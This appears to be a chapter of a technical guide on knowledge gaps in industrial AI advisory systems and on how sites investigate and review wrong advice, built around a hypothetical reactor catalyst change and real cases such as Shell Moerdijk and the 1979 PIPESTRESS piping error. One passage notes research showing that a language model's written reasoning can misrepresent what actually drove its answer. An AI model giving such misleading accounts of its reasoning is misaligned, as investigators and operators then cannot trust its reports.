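Until March, a condition about the catalyst would have made no difference to the advice, so some checks might have discouraged anyone from including it. CHECK, for example, looked for unnecessary conditions, according to *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*.

A better precaution is to state each rule's assumptions in the rule itself. ONCOCIN's rules specified the drugs and treatments they applied to. If the reactor's four rules had specified "original catalyst only", entering the new catalyst in March would have left four combinations with no advice. The checking program would have reported all four, and the operator would have seen a blank instead of a wrong recommendation. The experiment by Wickens and colleagues suggests that a blank is less harmful. Someone still has to recognize that the rules assume a particular catalyst, but listing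 what a plant currently uses is easier than predicting what will change.

Adding every imaginable condition isn't practical. With n yes-or-no conditions there are 2ⁿ combinations, so 20 conditions give just over a million. A computer can search a table that size for blanks, but a chemist can't check every row for bad advice. Engineers therefore have to choose a few conditions, and they can create a gap by leaving out one that matters.

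### Models that learn from data

In a learned model, the counterpart of an unwritten condition is a situation absent from the training data.

Software can detect some of these situations. If the cooling water was between 10°C and 25°C in every training record, the software can warn the operator when it reaches 32°C. The catalyst problem is harder to detect because all the readings are familiar. A fast rise with normal coolant flow occurred many times before March, and only its likely cause has changed. A check for unusual readings would therefore miss the problem, as the reactor's rules did.

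More data from before March wouldn't help either, since none of it involves the new catalyst. Learned models are usually tested on how well they predict data held back from training. If that data also comes from before March, the model could score very well and still be wrong about the plant as it now runs, so the site would need results from the new catalyst.

### Language models that search documents

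A language model that retrieves documents can give the same bad advice for three reasons. The document it needed may not be in the store. The document may be there, but the search didn't retrieve it. Or the search retrieved it, but the model didn't use it.

Suppose the hypothetical site has replaced its old rules with such a system, and an operator asks why the temperature is rising while coolant flow is normal. The store contains a notice about the new catalyst that mentions the supplier, the delivery date and "higher activity", but not temperature, coolant or sensors. A search for similar wording could easily miss the notice and return the old sensor procedure instead.

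An engineer can separate the three failures in order:

1. Search the store by hand for a passage that supports the correct advice. If there isn't one, the document is missing.
2. If the passage exists, look in the log for the passages that the software gave the model. If the right one isn't among them, the search failed.
3. If the model did receive it, the model failed to use it.

The engineer can confirm the result by giving the model the right passage directly and asking the same question several times, because the answers vary. If the model recommends stopping in 19 of 20 attempts with the passage and in 2 of 20 without it, the search was the main problem. If it recommends stopping in only 5 of 20 even with the passage, repairing the search won't be enough. The test depends on a log of what the software retrieved at the time, since a search run months later may find different documents.

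Only the missing document is strictly a knowledge gap. In the other two cases, the knowledge base held the necessary information, but the software failed to deliver or apply it. The operator can't see the difference, but if a site responds to a failed search by writing another document, the software may fail to find that one too.

The needed knowledge may also be spread over several documents. *From Detection to Action* (2026), on language-model agents that help plants recover from faults, describes plant knowledge as distributed across many kinds of engineering records. The catalyst notice gives the higher activity and a design sheet gives the cooling capacity, but neither states that the reaction can produce heat faster than the coolant can remove it. An engineer who finds both documents in the store has to decide whether a model could reasonably combine them. If not, it is safer to treat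 the unwritten conclusion as missing.

### The Swedish humidity sensor

The Swedish research institute RISE tested AI agents on a simulated timber dryer at a sawmill. According to Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, the agents monitored the dryer, diagnosed faults and could request actions within set limits. A humidity sensor then gradually began giving false readings, and none of the AI models identified the fault. The false readings led to damaged timber in the simulation, and no alarm went off.

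Elektroniktidningen doesn't name the models or give the number of runs, so the trial can serve as a warning about a type of fault but can't provide an error rate. The trial is part of a project on connecting industrial control systems to modern IT. The project runs from April 2026 to April 2029, according to *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), a page from Vinnova, the Swedish agency that funds the project.

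The immediate cause was bad data. But sensors often drift, and an agent meant to diagnose faults should sometimes notice, so the trial also raises the question of what the agents lacked.

RISE's researchers treat this partly as a lack of knowledge. They plan to attach descriptions to the data, including what each sensor measures, where it is, its unit and which values are reasonable. For example, 50 degrees is normal in a timber dryer but alarming in a cooling system. These descriptions would expose a wildly wrong reading or a mistaken unit. They would be less useful for detecting slow drift, because a drifting value can stay within the reasonable range for a long time.

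A sensor fault might not even change the reading. Suppose a timber dryer's controller aims for 60% humidity, but its sensor has drifted and reads 10 points too high. The controller dries the air until the display shows 60%, when the real humidity is 50%, and the timber dries too quickly and cracks. The evidence would be elsewhere, such as in vents open wider than usual or timber losing weight too fast.

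An agent without access to those measurements can't detect the drift, however much it knows about timber. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, similarly describes an agent as exactly as good as its tools let it see. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reaches the related conclusion that AI agents in general need an external reference to detect a corrupted but plausible value.

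A lack of tools is therefore the best guess, but another experiment could settle the question. RISE could run the simulation with a second measurement, with an explanation of how the two measurements should relate, with both, and with neither. If the agents succeed with only the explanation, they already had the evidence but lacked the knowledge to interpret it. If they succeed with only the measurement, they lacked a tool. If they need both, they lacked both the tool and the knowledge. If they fail even with both, the weakness is in the models' reasoning.

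Other research offers little help. *Exploring LLM-based Frameworks for Fault Diagnosis* (2025), which tested two OpenAI models on a simulated heating and ventilation system, calls separating real faults from sensor drift "particularly challenging" and leaves it for future work. Alhazmi's tests included no added sensor faults. Making AI systems more likely to treat sensors as faulty wouldn't be enough either. That might have saved the timber, but the hypothetical reactor's software made the opposite mistake and classified a working thermometer as faulty.

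### When an AI writes the first draft

Engineers can also introduce gaps before an advisory system exists, while listing what could go wrong. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that an AI-drafted list can narrow what human analysts look for.

The paper proposes four ways this could happen. The draft's categories influence which hazards people think of. Checking the listed items leaves less time to look for others. An analyst who thinks of a hazard that the AI didn't list may doubt it and drop it. And managers who see a draft appear in minutes may shorten the schedule. In the reactor's table, reviewers would carefully check every row without asking whether a column is missing.

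Siddique turns this into a formula. Suppose a person working alone finds 85% of the hazards and an AI finds 65%. When the person starts from the AI's draft, the first three effects multiply their ability to find what the AI missed by 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, and a shorter schedule multiplies it by 0.6. The person then finds about 8.6% of the hazards the AI missed (0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6). Together they find about 68% of all hazards (65% + 35% × 8.6%), less than the 85% the person finds alone. If the person makes a list first and then asks the AI what is missing, the formula gives 90%.

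All of these numbers rest on values that Siddique chose as illustrations and says nobody has measured in safety engineering. The ranking also depends heavily on the schedule. The 90% figure assumes that the person has full time for the first list, but the paper's description allows for time pressure at that stage too. With the same factor of 0.6, that person would find 51% alone and about 67% with the AI's help, slightly less than when starting from the draft. The paper also understates how good the AI must be for starting from its draft to do no harm, giving a threshold of 74% when its formula gives about 84%.

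Most of the measurements Siddique cites are of the quality of AI drafts. In a 2025 study, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios that four language models wrote for hazard and operability studies were valid. In another, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 listed. Newer models may do better. The closest evidence on people's performance comes from an experiment with 758 management consultants, who did worse by 19 percentage points when they used AI on a task beyond its abilities. This supports the general concern, although the consultants weren't looking for hazards.

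The idea is still plausible because it fits the laboratory evidence on automation bias, and Siddique calls for controlled studies to test it. A site could run a small study itself. Half its engineers would get an AI-written hazard list for a reactor, with the change of catalyst deliberately left out, and the other half would get a blank page and the same time. The site would then count how many in each group mention the catalyst.

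## How an investigation traces the error to its causes

On the morning after the hypothetical operator stopped the feed, site staff know that the tool recommended feeding and that the temperature rise was real, but they don't yet know whether the fault lay in a sensor, the software, the screen or the rules. To find out, investigators preserve the evidence, build a timeline and reproduce the advice. They then change one element at a time to see which ones made the advice wrong, and ask how the faulty elements got there.

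### Copy first, repair later

An engineer who corrects the rule that same night, meaning to help, can easily destroy evidence by overwriting what may be the only copy of the version that gave the advice. Investigators should copy six things before anyone makes repairs.

| What to copy | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Software or model version, with its settings | Whether a rerun uses the same system |
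| Knowledge base | Which rules and facts the system had at the time |
| Inputs as the software received them | Whether a bad sensor or old data misled it |
| Documents retrieved, for a language model | What the model had in front of it |
| Screen display | What the operator could read, and where |
| Operator actions | When the operator accepted or rejected the advice |

The inputs need particular care. If the plant's archive keeps one-minute averages but the software reads the thermometer every second, a five-second spike may have triggered the advice without showing up in the archive.

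CISA recommends logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, and giving the AI its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and other machines. Without that separation, investigators may be unable to tell whether a person or the AI changed a setting.

Investigators should also preserve the operator's memory of events by interviewing them before showing them any test results, because a person who has just learned that the catalyst was to blame may sincerely but falsely remember having suspected it.

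### A timeline with corrected clocks

Each system on a site may keep its own time. Suppose the advisory server logged "continue feeding" at 02:14:40, and the control system logged the end of the feed at 02:14:10. The operator seems to have stopped the feed 30 seconds before the advice appeared, which would mean there was no override. But if the server's clock was 75 seconds fast, the advice appeared at 02:13:25, and the operator rejected it 45 seconds later.

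The best time to build the timeline is while people can still answer questions. In an exercise run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2018), a team applied STEP, which plots events in time order, and other investigation methods to a real explosion. The team warned that an analyst working only from a finished accident report may be left with many questions about when things happened and what caused them.

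The timeline for the hypothetical reactor has to start well before November. It should include the order for the new catalyst, the approval of the change in March and every software update since.

### Replaying the advice

Investigators next run a copy of the system, disconnected from the plant, on the recorded inputs. If the copy doesn't repeat the original advice, it is incomplete or its output varies from run to run. If it does, they can begin a replay, in which they change one thing and run the copy again.

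Suppose the hypothetical system's plant data still name the original catalyst. The replays might go like this:

| Change | Advice |
|---|---|
| None | Continue feeding |
| Use the second thermometer's reading | Continue feeding |
| Use the previous software version | Continue feeding |
| Correct the plant data to name the new catalyst | Continue feeding |
| Limit the rule to the original catalyst | Continue feeding |
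| Correct the plant data and limit the rule | No advice |

Neither of the two catalyst changes has any effect alone. Correcting the plant data makes no difference under the original rule, which does not check the catalyst. The limited rule does check it, but the uncorrected data still contain the old name. An investigator who tried only single changes would have cleared both the rule and the data, although both were faulty.

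Investigators should therefore also try pairs of changes. Four elements make only six pairs, but 20 make 190, so in a larger system they would have to choose pairs they have some reason to suspect.

### Walking back through the rules

In a rule-based system, investigators can also work backwards from the advice. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, demonstrated this with TEIRESIAS, the Stanford program that suggested missing conditions for new rules. It worked alongside MYCIN, which identified the likely bacteria behind an infection and recommended antibiotics. TEIRESIAS kept a detailed record of MYCIN's reasoning and led an expert back through it:

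1. MYCIN named two bacteria, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas*. The expert answered that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that two others were missing.
2. TEIRESIAS displayed Rule 184, which had produced *Pseudomonas*. One of its conditions was that the organism's broader category was unknown. The expert accepted the rule but said MYCIN should have been able to work out the category.
3. TEIRESIAS displayed two rules that could have supplied the category and marked the condition that had blocked each. For example, one applied only to infections that patients caught in hospital. The expert said both rules were correct and neither should have applied to this patient.
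4. That left a missing rule. The expert wrote one that inferred the category from the type of infection, where the sample came from and how the organism had entered the body.
5. TEIRESIAS reran the case on the saved answers. *Pseudomonas* disappeared and the two missing bacteria appeared, because a further rule could now use the category.

One new rule corrected three errors. TEIRESIAS also prompted the expert to explain why they had added it, and stored the explanation with the rule's author, the date and the patient's case. MYCIN's developers had sometimes found old rules that seemed to make little sense, with no record of why anyone had written them.

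This was a demonstration rather than a test, because Davis created the gap by deleting a rule and, according to the log, wrote the replacement himself. The method also assumes that the program applies its rules correctly, so any error must be in the rules.

In the hypothetical reactor case, the investigator can quickly trace the advice to one rule, whose two conditions, a fast rise and normal coolant flow, were both true. The investigator then has to ask an expert whether the rule is correct. A chemist who hasn't heard about the new catalyst will say yes, and the search will end without finding the fault. TEIRESIAS could show an expert where to look, but the expert had to already know the right answer.

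*Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (1985) describes a later system that relied less on the user and used stored justifications to construct possible explanations of why a rule had failed. If the reactor's rule had included the justification "the reaction cannot heat the vessel quickly while coolant is flowing", the chemist could have checked whether it held for the current plant.

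### Models without readable rules

A learned predictor's advice to "continue feeding" comes from thousands or millions of numbers that the training process adjusted together, so investigators can't trace it to a single rule or number. They can still replay the recorded inputs and vary them, for example by raising the coolant temperature until the advice changes.

Investigators can also use software that estimates how much each input contributed to the result. For the hypothetical reactor, it might correctly attribute the advice to the fast rise and the normal flow. It couldn't identify the catalyst, because the catalyst was never an input. Investigators would find that gap by comparing the training data with the plant and discovering that no records came from after March.

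With a language model, investigators can remove one retrieved document at a time and ask the question again to see whether the answer changes. The model's own explanation of its answer is weak evidence. *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (Lehle and Kaesmayr, 2026) cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues, which showed that the reasoning a language model writes out can systematically misrepresent what drove its answer. An explanation that investigators request a week later is even weaker evidence, because the model generates it afresh.

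Investigators can still use such an explanation as a hypothesis to test. Suppose the model attributes its advice to an old sensor procedure. Investigators can remove that procedure and ask the original question 100 times. If the model recommends feeding as often as before, the explanation was wrong.

Lehle and Kaesmayr propose a design that doesn't depend on the model's explanations. People write the knowledge base, and each change creates a new version that the AI can read but not alter. The system records which version each step used, so investigators can establish what the system did and what information it used, even if they can't establish why. Lehle and Kaesmayr designed it for analyzing texts such as interviews and haven't tested it in practice, but a plant could keep the same kind of record.

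CISA suggests that operators request clear documentation of how an AI reached its output. The agency also says it is an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for industrial control.

### When the answer varies

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so one rerun is weak evidence of what the operator saw. Suppose the model recommends feeding in 2% of runs on the November inputs. Twenty reruns would then have a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of never producing that recommendation, so a supplier who gets 20 good answers has not shown that the operator misread the screen. Investigators would need 149 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the recommendation at least once.

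Investigators also need enough runs when they compare two conditions. If the model gives bad advice in 12 of 200 runs with a certain document and 2 of 200 without it, the document probably matters, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time. With 20 runs of each, they might see one bad answer with the document and none without it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

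Investigators can also lower the randomness setting. This makes the answers more alike, but it means testing a different configuration from the one the operator used.

### A real change of catalyst

Replay can show that the catalyst condition was missing, but not why. Finding out why can mean going far back, as it did after a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, on 3 June 2014. The plant used conventional automation, not AI, but the accident involved a catalyst that had changed.

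Staff had replaced the catalyst and were warming the reactor with liquid ethylbenzene. According to KIVI's *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk*, an article from the Dutch engineers' institute, they assumed this was safe because of a 1977 test on the catalyst then in use. The plant and the catalyst had changed since, and the ethylbenzene reacted with the newer catalyst, producing heat that caused a runaway reaction. The Dutch Safety Board's *Explosions MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* reports two injured employees and debris 800 metres away.

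KIVI's *Boom what happened* summarises a talk by a Shell safety engineer, who explained that the company had left this reaction out of its runaway tests because staff assumed the liquid was inert. They therefore did not run the test that could have disproved that assumption.

Shell had a procedure for managing changes, but Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, finds that staff generally did not follow it or use it effectively. The change of catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites, though without an explosion. Investigators of the hypothetical reactor should consider this history before blaming a missing line on a form.

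### Asking why five times

The simplest way to look for deeper causes is to keep asking "why". On the hypothetical reactor, the answers might be:

1. **Why did the tool recommend feeding?** Its rule attributed a fast rise with normal coolant flow to a faulty sensor.
2. **Why was that wrong?** The rule had no condition for the catalyst.
3. **Why had nobody added one?** Nobody reviewed the rule when the site changed the catalyst.
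4. **Why not?** The change procedure listed the drawings, alarms, trip settings and operating instructions to update, but not the advisory system.
5. **Why not?** The site thought the supplier maintained the rules, while the supplier was waiting for the site to report changes.

A small team could work through the five questions in an afternoon, and the answers lead from a line of software to a problem between two companies. But each question gets only one answer, and the first could have had another. The tool also recommended feeding because the rule's author thought it acceptable to keep feeding a reactor with a faulty thermometer. That answer leads to the author's reliance on the automatic trip, which the five questions miss.

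### Drawing a fault tree

A fault tree can have several branches. The analyst writes an unwanted event, such as "the vessel bursts", at the top and works down through the combinations of events that could cause it. An AND gate means that all the events directly below it must happen, and an OR gate means that any one event directly below it is enough.

The hypothetical reactor bursts during a real temperature rise only if the operator keeps feeding it, the trip fails, and the relief valve fails. The operator keeps feeding it only if the advice is wrong and no one overrides it. A bad sensor, a faulty rule, a software defect, or a misleading display can each make the advice wrong.

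Investigators can also use the tree to calculate how often the vessel would burst. Suppose operators follow the wrong advice in 40% of real rises, and the trip and the relief valve each fail 1 time in 100. If these events are independent, the vessel bursts in 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.01 of real rises, or 1 in 25,000.

The new catalyst could make that figure badly wrong. If engineers chose the relief valve for the slower reaction, it may be too small for the faster one. The chance of a burst would then be 0.4 × 0.01, or 1 in 250, even if the valve worked perfectly. Something similar happened at Moerdijk, where pressure rose too fast for the relief devices. An analyst can add an undersized valve to the tree only if they think of that possibility.

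### Asking why each decision made sense

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) partly because many accidents involve parts that work as intended. According to her *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, no physical safety device failed before the vessels burst. One device shut the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, as its designers intended, but this trapped the gas that was building up.

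CAST treats safety as a matter of control. The investigator diagrams everyone and everything that controls the process, from valves and software up to managers and regulators. Starting at the bottom, the investigator then asks what each controller was responsible for, what unsafe action it took or necessary action it omitted, and why. Often the controller's model of the process, which in software consists of stored data and rules, was wrong.

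Leveson examines why the operators at Moerdijk turned up the heat when the reactor was already in danger. They had never before started this unit after a catalyst change, which happened only every three or four years. The temperature seemed to be rising too slowly. Their instructions omitted critical limits or gave wrong ones, and the control system was set up for normal production, so it gave them little help. Everyone, including the designers, believed that the liquid could not react with the catalyst.

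On the hypothetical reactor, CAST might produce this:

| Who | Decision | Why it made sense |
|---|---|---|
| Process engineer | Approved the catalyst without a review of the tool's rules | The engineer completed every item on the change form |
| Site software team | Left the rules alone | The team installed the supplier's updates and assumed these covered the rules |
| Supplier | Did not ask about process changes | The contract required the site to report them, and no report came |
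| Site manager | Signed the contract without naming an owner for the rules | The tool only gave advice, so it looked like office software |
| Operator | Stopped the feed against the advice | The cooling water was too warm for a sensor fault |

Nobody in the table was careless. The change form did not include the software, the software team never saw the form, and nobody told the supplier about the process. Asking the five "whys" also revealed the unclear ownership, but the CAST analysis shows why it looked acceptable to each party. The CAST analysis also covers the operator's good decision, which the site would want to make easier for the next person.

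CAST takes longer because the investigator has to interview all these people, including the supplier's staff. Leveson worked from the official accident report on Moerdijk and had to leave many entries as questions, such as why the designers had provided no emergency stop button for the unit. There is also little proof that CAST prevents more accidents than simpler methods. The main comparison Leveson describes tested a related method for finding hazards in advance.

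A site could reasonably use repeated "whys" for a small event inside one department, a fault tree to see which protections remained, and CAST when several organisations share the problem, as they do here. Many sites would need training first. Wood and Allford (2025), in *Handbook for Learning Lessons from Chemical Incidents*, note that engineering courses do not widely teach how to investigate incidents for lessons.

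### Is there a root cause?

Leveson objects to the idea of a root cause. Accidents have many causes, and an investigator usually finds the "root" by following a chain of events back until one seems a suitable place to stop. The stopping point is often an operator, because it is hard to trace causes back through a person's decision. The organisation then corrects only that cause and has what she calls an illusion of control until the next accident.

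The five "whys" are open to this objection because the fix depends on where the investigator stops. An investigator would edit a rule after stopping at the second answer or add a line to a form after stopping at the fourth, and a sixth question might have led to the purchasing department.

One reply is that an event can have several root causes, if a root cause is any cause whose removal would prevent this error and others like it. Investigators can test each candidate against that definition. Limiting the rule to the original catalyst would prevent this error, but not a similar one after the site changes a pump or a raw material. Adding the advisory system to the change form would cover those changes too, provided that somebody receives the form and knows what to do with it. The missing line on the form and the missing owner are therefore both root causes, and the site has to deal with both.

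Another reply is that every investigation has to stop somewhere, and CAST's investigators also choose which organisations to include. In Leveson's model, the root cause of every accident is that the controls were not good enough to prevent it. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't tell a site what to do next. An investigator can at least state the stopping rule, for example "we stopped at causes that neither the site nor the supplier could change".

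The objection still applies to reports that name a single cause and end the investigation there. The term "root cause" encourages such reports, and "causes" would usually work just as well.

### What people knew in March

Hindsight bias makes a past event seem more predictable than it was. Once investigators know about the catalyst, the engineer's failure to think of the advisory software looks like an obvious mistake. Leveson treats phrases such as "she should have" in a report as a sign of this bias and recommends asking why the action made sense at the time.

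A site can check its judgement of the process engineer by giving the March paperwork to five engineers who haven't heard about the November event and asking them what else needs updating. If none of them mentions the advisory system, the process engineer did what most colleagues would have done, and a reprimand would change very little. If four of them mention it, the investigators need to explain why the process engineer didn't.

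Hindsight can also make an event look less serious than it was. Nothing burst in November, so a manager may see a software error and a good catch by the operator. Staff at a Shell plant in Nanhai, China, which had the same design as the one at Moerdijk, had seen a runaway hundreds of degrees hotter than anyone had estimated. Leveson reports that this led nobody to reconsider the danger.

### Access to the supplier's system

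The site may not be able to do much of this alone, because the supplier may treat its rules or model as a trade secret, or run the system on its own computers and replace the November version within weeks.

CISA advises sites to negotiate contracts that oblige suppliers to describe AI features explicitly, and to ask for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. It also wants sites and suppliers to define their roles clearly, partly to avoid confusion over responsibility after an incident. This list would help investigators identify the version, but it wouldn't contain the rule about fast temperature rises. For that, a contract needs to give the site a right to replay and require the supplier to keep old versions for an agreed time.

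If the supplier refuses to hand over the system, the supplier can run the replays on inputs the site chooses. The site can include some past cases whose answers are in its logs. For a rule-based system, even one mismatch means the supplier is running a different version or different settings. A language model's answers vary from run to run, so the site would have to compare how often each answer appears.

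This doesn't remove the supplier's interest in the result. An outside specialist who signs a confidentiality agreement could examine the rules and report only what is relevant to the event. Some countries have independent investigators for serious accidents. The Dutch Safety Board's (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid) full report, *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), explains that the board works independently of the parties and does not address guilt.

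### Duties to investigate

CISA's advice is voluntary, but US regulations require some investigations. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety management standard covers sites that hold more than set quantities of listed dangerous chemicals. Employers at these sites must investigate any incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release, and must start within 48 hours.

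If the hypothetical reactor came under that standard, the employer might argue that the November event didn't count, because the trip and the relief valve were still in place. That argument would be weak if nobody had checked whether the relief valve was adequate for the new catalyst. An employer who waited for the result of that check before deciding whether the event counted could easily miss the deadline.

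The standard requires a team that includes someone who knows the process, a contractor's employee if the contractor's work was involved, and other people with the knowledge and experience to investigate the incident thoroughly. For the hypothetical reactor, those other people should include someone who understands the advisory software. The duty falls on the employer, not the software's supplier, so the employer may have to persuade the supplier to send that person. The report must list the factors, in the plural, that contributed to the incident, so an employer can't meet the requirement by naming the rule and ignoring the change form.

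The legal deadline for starting an investigation is forty-eight hours, which may be too late to preserve the digital evidence. If the supplier's server deletes its record of inputs after a day, a team can meet the deadline and still have no inputs to replay.

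## How past decisions made under the fault are found and reassessed

At the hypothetical site, investigators trace the November advice to a rule that ignored the catalyst. The site has been using that rule for eight months. One operator stopped the feed, but nobody knows how often others had followed the same advice or how it affected the reactor. To find out, the site needs a retrospective review of its decisions.

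### Extent of condition and extent of cause

US nuclear inspectors assess the extent of a fault separately from the extent of its cause. The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Program* (2022) defines extent of condition as how far the actual condition exists in a plant's other processes, programmes, equipment or human performance, and extent of cause as the potential for the root cause to exist in those places.

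The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026), in effect since July, gives an example in which someone had misaligned a plant's emergency water system. Checking that system's other valves would address the extent of condition. The fire-protection staff considered the cause instead. Their equipment used the same tagging and alignment method, so they asked for training for everyone in the department and a change to their own procedure.

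At the hypothetical site, extent of condition covers any other reactor that uses the same rule with the new catalyst, and everything the rule has already affected. Extent of cause starts from the change form, which didn't list the advisory system, so any change since the site installed the system may have left a rule out of date. Suppose the site fitted a larger pump in June and the system still checks its vibration against the old pump's limits. Searching for the faulty rule wouldn't find this error, because it is unrelated to the catalyst.

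EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, warns in its guidance that the need for a review of extent may become clear only during the causal analysis, or even during repairs. The hypothetical site had no reason to check the pump until somebody noticed the gap in the change form. Discoveries like this may mean reopening a review several times.

### What a laboratory does about a bad gauge

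Reviews of this kind are already routine for measuring instruments. If an organisation finds an instrument unfit for its purpose, the 2015 edition of ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, requires it to determine whether earlier measurements are still valid and to take appropriate action. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires them to analyse the impact on previous results.

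Suppose a laboratory tests vessels that must withstand 20 bar. In June it finds that a gauge that was accurate in January now reads 0.5 bar too high. Every test done with that gauge since January is now suspect, and the records show which tests used it. A vessel that passed at a recorded 21 bar was under at least 20.5 bar, so its result stands. A vessel that passed at a recorded 20.3 bar may have been under only 19.8 bar, so the laboratory has to repeat the test.

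A site could use much of this process to review past AI advice. The instrument review starts automatically, without anyone having to suspect harm or assign blame. It goes back to the last date when the instrument was known to be accurate, and it relies on records that link each result to the instrument.

But the comparison fails in several ways. The laboratory can sort its results by arithmetic because the gauge's error has a known limit, but no correction factor exists for the reactor's rule, which was right most of the time and badly wrong the rest. A bench test would also reveal that the gauge had changed, whereas the rule was unchanged, so the tool would have passed if the site had repeated its original acceptance tests in October. Advice such as a four-year inspection interval also has no reference instrument to check it against. With a language model, even running the same input again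 may not reproduce what the operator read in May.

### A software error at five nuclear reactors

The best historical parallel is a calculation program from the 1970s, not an AI system. Its users were designers rather than operators, but their decisions stayed in force for years, as decisions based on slow advice do.

The engineering firm Stone & Webster used the program PIPESTRESS to check whether pipes and their supports at nuclear plants could withstand an earthquake. The program calculated the peak load from each direction of shaking separately, then added the loads with their plus and minus signs. If horizontal shaking put a peak load of 10 on a support and vertical shaking put a peak load of −8, the program would give a total of 2. But the peaks may come at different moments, so they may not cancel. A newer method takes the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives √(100 +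 64), or about 12.8.

The size of the error varied from pipe to pipe, so engineers had to recalculate each case. According to the NRC's *Seismic Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979), the error became significant where horizontal and vertical shaking each produced loads in both directions.

The NRC's *Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) describes how the error was found by accident. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, engineers were modifying the emergency water system and correcting some valve weights that were wrong in the manufacturer's drawings. They recalculated the stresses with a newer program and found some that were too high. The plant's operator, Duquesne Light, reported this to the NRC on 26 October 1978.

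The company first blamed hand calculations. According to a chronology the NRC (1979) sent to Congress, an inspector asked within about a week how anyone knew that the error was limited to six points in the piping, one system and this plant. Those were the right questions, but answering them took four months.

The company's reviewers were looking for the wrong fault, and they considered only the 103 pipe lines that engineers had originally analysed by hand. They rechecked 55 of these and accepted the other 48 because they had satisfactory results from 1974, but those results came from PIPESTRESS, the faulty program. In December the company reported that it had completed its corrective action.

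The inspector kept asking, and in January one NRC office sent a memo to another, but no one noticed until February that the memo had not formally transferred responsibility. Stone & Webster would not send out a sample run because it considered the data proprietary, so it brought one to a meeting on 8 March 1979, where NRC staff discovered how the program added the loads.

Five days later the NRC ordered Beaver Valley and four other reactors with piping analysed by the same program to shut down within 48 hours. The NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* explains that the agency acted so fast because a single earthquake could have broken a cooling pipe and also disabled the emergency system meant to deal with the break.

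In April the NRC asked every nuclear plant in operation or under construction whether its designers had added earthquake loads in this way. It asked about the method rather than the program's name, so that the replies would also reveal other programs with the same fault. Operating plants had ten days to reply. The NRC reported that the owners of 25 operating reactors acknowledged using the method. It also addressed extent of cause by asking plants to confirm that they had checked all their piping programs against standard problems or other programs.

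The number of affected pipes varied widely among the five reactors. At Maine Yankee, the NRC first thought the problem was extensive, but it turned out to involve 19 lines. Replacement power cost about $450,000 a day, so the ten weeks under the order cost roughly $31 million. Better records of which lines the program had analysed might have shortened that period.

At Beaver Valley, engineers had to modify six pipe supports, add three shock absorbers and reinforce at least one connection. About 95% of the calculated stresses and loads were acceptable for the earthquake the plant was designed to survive. The rest might have reached their limits at as little as 40% of that ground acceleration. Most of the old decisions were sound, but identifying which ones required redoing the calculations.

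The review could have started more than four years earlier. In December 1974 the regulator published guidance for future designs on acceptable ways to combine earthquake loads, but its staff did not check whether older plants had used unacceptable ones. The review also took a long time to finish. Parameter, Inc.'s *Closeout of IE Bulletin 79-07* found that the NRC could close the matter for 111 of 124 facilities, but proposed more follow-up for the other 13.

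Nuclear plants have had similar reviews before and since. In April 1978, the NRC ordered a change to Beaver Valley's licence over an error in the plant's emergency-cooling analysis, which led to a revised analysis. In 2012, the NRC asked the operators of 11 reactors to recheck how hot their fuel could get in an accident, because of a problem with a system developed by Westinghouse (Nixon, 2012, *Computer error affects 11 nuclear power plants*).

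### Finding the affected advice

The hypothetical site first sets the fault window, the period from when the fault could first have affected advice until the site withdrew or repaired the system. The window opens when the new catalyst first went into the reactor, which may not be the day a manager approved it. If the site ran trial batches with the catalyst in February, the window opens then. It closes when the site stopped using the last copy of the rule, so a second reactor that kept using the rule after November would extend the window.

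The rule's other weakness is that it advises continuing to feed a reactor when its thermometer is suspect. If the site counts this as a fault too, it needs a different review period, starting on the day the rule was written, perhaps years earlier.

Next, the reviewers write an automated test that checks each record to see whether this rule produced the advice while the new catalyst was in the reactor. If the log doesn't name the rule, they can search for the conditions that trigger it, a fast rise with normal coolant flow. A learned predictor has no separate rule to search for, so they would run all the past inputs through the old and corrected models and find the cases where the answers differ. With a language model, they can look for answers that drew on an outdated procedure, but the log won't show that a document was missing, so they also have to search by subject.

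A test that is too broad is better than one that is too narrow, because reviewers can discard a harmless case later but will never see a case that the test excluded. At Beaver Valley, the test was whether engineers had analysed a line by hand, which left out lines that only the faulty program had analysed.

The hypothetical system made 1,800 recommendations between March and November, and the faulty rule produced 120 of them. Operators accepted 114 and overrode 6. "Accepted" means only that the feed continued, since the log doesn't show whether an operator agreed or never read the message.

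The review should include rejected advice because it can still influence a decision. An engineer who would have chosen two years between inspections may reject the software's recommendation of four years and settle on three, so the advice adds a year even though the log records an override.

Other people may have relied on the advice without seeing it. Suppose an engineer decided in October how often to test the high-temperature trip. A trip that has to act often needs frequent tests, so the engineer counted the real temperature rises in the shift log. The operators had copied the tool's diagnoses into that log, so several real rises were listed as sensor faults. The engineer therefore counted too few and chose to test the trip half as often. Reviewers can find such decisions by listing everyone who receives the tool's output, as well as any software trained on it. Lehle and Kaesmayr propose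 that each record point to the earlier records it depends on. Reviewers could follow those links in reverse, from a piece of faulty advice to the decisions that relied on it.

### Judging the 120 cases

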